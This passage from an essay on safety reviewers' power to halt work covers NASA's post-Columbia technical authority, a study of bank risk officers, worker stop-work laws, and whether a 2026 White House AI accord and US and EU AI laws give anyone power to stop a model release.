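In January 2003, foam from the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia hit the shuttle's wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven. The accident investigators found that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for funding. They recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters, that would set technical requirements and decide on every request for an exemption. It would have no responsibility for costs or schedules.

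NASA set up a technical authority and later divided the role among engineering, safety and medical staff whose funding did not come from the programmes they checked. The arrangement was tested in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight since the Columbia accident. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, and Christopher Scolese, its chief engineer, went on record against launching because foam might again break off the tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. O'Connor and Scolese did not appeal, and the shuttle returned safely.

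Two senior officials had therefore formally opposed a launch that NASA badly wanted. Griffin could still overrule them, since the head of an organisation can usually take back authority delegated to others, but he had to do so openly and take responsibility for the decision.

A study of American banks provides evidence from more organisations. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, examined 72 large bank holding companies, which are companies that own banks. They built a yearly index of how strong and independent each company's risk management was, based on six facts:

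- whether it had a chief risk officer responsible for the whole company
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the company's five best-paid executives
- the risk officer's pay, excluding shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had banking or finance experience
- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the companies.

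The researchers combined these six facts into an index using principal component analysis, a statistical method that derives the weights from how the facts vary together, so the researchers didn't have to choose the weights themselves. They then compared the index with "tail risk", the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7 per cent across the sample.

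Companies that scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. They also had a smaller proportion of bad loans, higher returns on assets and better stock returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next, even when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each company only with itself over time.

Merely having a chief risk officer cannot explain these differences in the crisis, because every company had one by 2008, up from 40 per cent in 1994. But in 2009 fewer than half had a risk officer among their five best-paid executives. The results also count against the idea that banks appoint risk managers only to satisfy supervisors, without giving them "any real powers". If that were generally true, a higher score should have made no difference to risk.

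A cautious bank might both take fewer risks and promote its risk officer, without the officer causing the caution. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this. Companies with high tail risk during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 scored lower on risk management over the following decade, and did not strengthen it more than others. Comparing each company with itself over time removes the effect of a lasting culture, but not of a change in attitude that affects both risk-taking and the officer's rank. Further tests suggested that such changes could not explain the whole result, though Ellul and Yerramilli acknowledged that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

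The index is also an indirect measure of power. Companies had to disclose the pay of only their five best-paid executives, so when the risk officer was not among them, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed a figure just below the fifth-highest. The index doesn't record whether the officer could block a trade or controlled their own budget. The study is good evidence that a risk officer's rank and an active board committee matter, but it doesn't show what a formal veto adds.

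### Protection and outside backing

Even a well-paid reviewer may fear dismissal. In the game with two teams, an order was worth giving if the chance of obedience, p, was at least 1/3. Suppose protection from reprisal halves the loss from a failed order, from 2 to 1, while a successful one is still worth 4. The expected payoff is now 4p − (1 − p), or 5p − 1, so an order is worth giving if p is at least 1/5. A reviewer who is sure the teams would ignore an order will still stay silent. Outside backing can help in that case by raising p, because engineers may be more willing to stop if they expect an inspector to support the order.

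Most Australian states combine the two. Under their shared model law, a trained health and safety representative may direct the workers they represent to stop work if there is a serious risk that is immediate or imminent. The representative must consult the employer first unless the danger is too urgent. Either side may call an inspector. The law forbids punishing representatives for using their powers, and in a case over such punishment, the employer generally has to prove that it acted for another reason. Employers may worry that representatives will stop work to gain leverage in a pay dispute, so the law also allows a court or tribunal to disqualify a representative who misuses the role.

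California's refinery rule, which took effect in October 2017, gives workers less authority than the U.S. Chemical Safety Board requested after Richmond, because only the operator in charge of a unit may order it to shut down. The Board still accepted the rule as an adequate alternative in July 2021, according to its *Recommendations Status Change Summary*. The summary discusses what the rule lacked in areas such as public reporting, but does not include the authority to stop work among those gaps.

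In 2016, a large stoppage occurred at Hanford, a former nuclear weapons site in Washington state where underground tanks hold radioactive waste. Dozens of workers had reported exposure to vapours from the tanks. The contractor said its monitoring had found no vapours above the legal limits, but in July the council representing the site's unions ordered tank work to stop unless everyone involved had a supplied air system. The contractor agreed to require supplied air, although crews wearing heavy air tanks work more slowly.

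Individual workers at Hanford could already stop work they thought unsafe. The union's order applied to everyone at once, so nobody had to guess whether colleagues would also stop, and managers could not end the stoppage by disciplining one person. Still, conditions at Hanford were unusually favourable to the union. The federal government was paying for the clean-up, so the contractor had less to lose from slower work than a refinery owner would.

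More generally, legal protection usually helps reviewers only after they have been punished. A dismissed reviewer may win compensation a year later, but by then colleagues have seen the dismissal and the release has gone out.

### Regular use and published records

People find a power easier to use when they have seen what happens to others who use it, as with the water crews who could easily hand over their jobs. A company whose reviewer rarely has reason to halt anything could rehearse by having the reviewer halt a minor release without warning and recording how long each team takes to stop. This would reveal practical problems, such as software that nobody knows how to withdraw. But it would test obedience only when little was at stake, and the teams might act differently before a major launch.

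Publishing a record of halts makes it harder for an executive to override the reviewer quietly. There is little direct evidence on whether this makes executives respect halts more, and evidence from medicine suggests that it could backfire. In 2003, the economist David Dranove and colleagues found that after New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery, hospitals and surgeons shifted towards healthier patients, and sicker patients fared worse. A company judged by its number of halts could similarly encourage the reviewer to halt trivial releases, or to record serious objections as advice. A more useful record would include what the reviewer objected to, what the team changed and who lifted the halt.

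### The White House accord

The accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 calls for several kinds of oversight, but published accounts of its terms mention no stopping power. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, companies are to monitor their models during training and use, "empower" an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for ensuring that the company fixes any problems.

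The team's job includes making sure that the company deals with the problems the team finds. The team might think this lets it hold back a model until a problem is fixed, while an executive might think it only means the team should keep reminding people. The board committee's mandate is also unclear because, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out, the accord does not specify what the committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem. The accord also sets no standards for an auditor's independence and does not require anyone to publish the audits.

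Its clearest contribution is a reporting line. According to Mascellino, the committee is to hear from the teams running the controls as well as from the auditors, so bad news need not pass through the chief executive. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the attack on Hugging Face. If directors had heard those concerns, they could at least have asked about them.

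On 3 December the White House announced dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then. A company could meet all these deadlines without giving anybody the power to stop a release.

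Outside backing for the teams is also uncertain. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, although Trump called it "morally binding". Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has suggested that auditors could report to company boards while the government can still check and enforce compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. That would strengthen an internal team's position, but so far he has only suggested it in an interview.

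### State and European law

Laws can impose penalties, which the accord does not, but the main American ones also leave the decision to stop with the company. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring summarises the recent state laws as requiring transparency plans, incident reports and, in Illinois, safety audits.

| Text | What it requires | Must anyone hold a stopping power? |
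|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | Monitoring, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | No |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | A published safety framework and incident reports | No |
| Article 26 of the EU AI Act | People with "authority" to oversee high-risk AI systems in use | Arguably yes, but over the use of a system and not the release of a model |

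SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they set risk thresholds, reduce risks and govern themselves, but lets them choose the details. A company could therefore write a reviewer's stopping power into its framework or leave it out. Including it would give the reviewer some legal support, because a company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million. That penalty is small for the companies concerned, since the framework requirement applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The company could still abolish the power, but a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

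SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a substantial danger to the authorities or to a manager who can investigate it. If a reviewer halted a release and explained the danger to such a manager, the law would protect the reviewer for giving the explanation, but it doesn't mention halting a release.

New York's RAISE Act is similar, but gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California normally allows 15 days. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments dropped the ban. It would have given a reviewer a strong argument for refusing a release, though it would not have given any particular person the power to refuse.

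Article 26 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a usable power. Organisations that use high-risk AI systems, such as a bank assessing loan applicants, must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support. Article 26 does not define "authority", but Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that an overseer can disregard their output or interrupt them with a stop button or similar control. An employee who needed a director's permission to press the button would hardly have the necessary authority. Even so, the overseer could stop only the bank's use of the system, not the developer's release of the underlying model.

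Article 26 of the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit and hiring, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. An organisation therefore needs to check the amended timetable for its type of system before treating the Article 26 duty as binding.

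The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models is closer to a sign-off rule. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to continue developing or releasing a model only if they have judged its most serious risks acceptable. But each company makes that judgement itself and need not give any one person the power to refuse approval.
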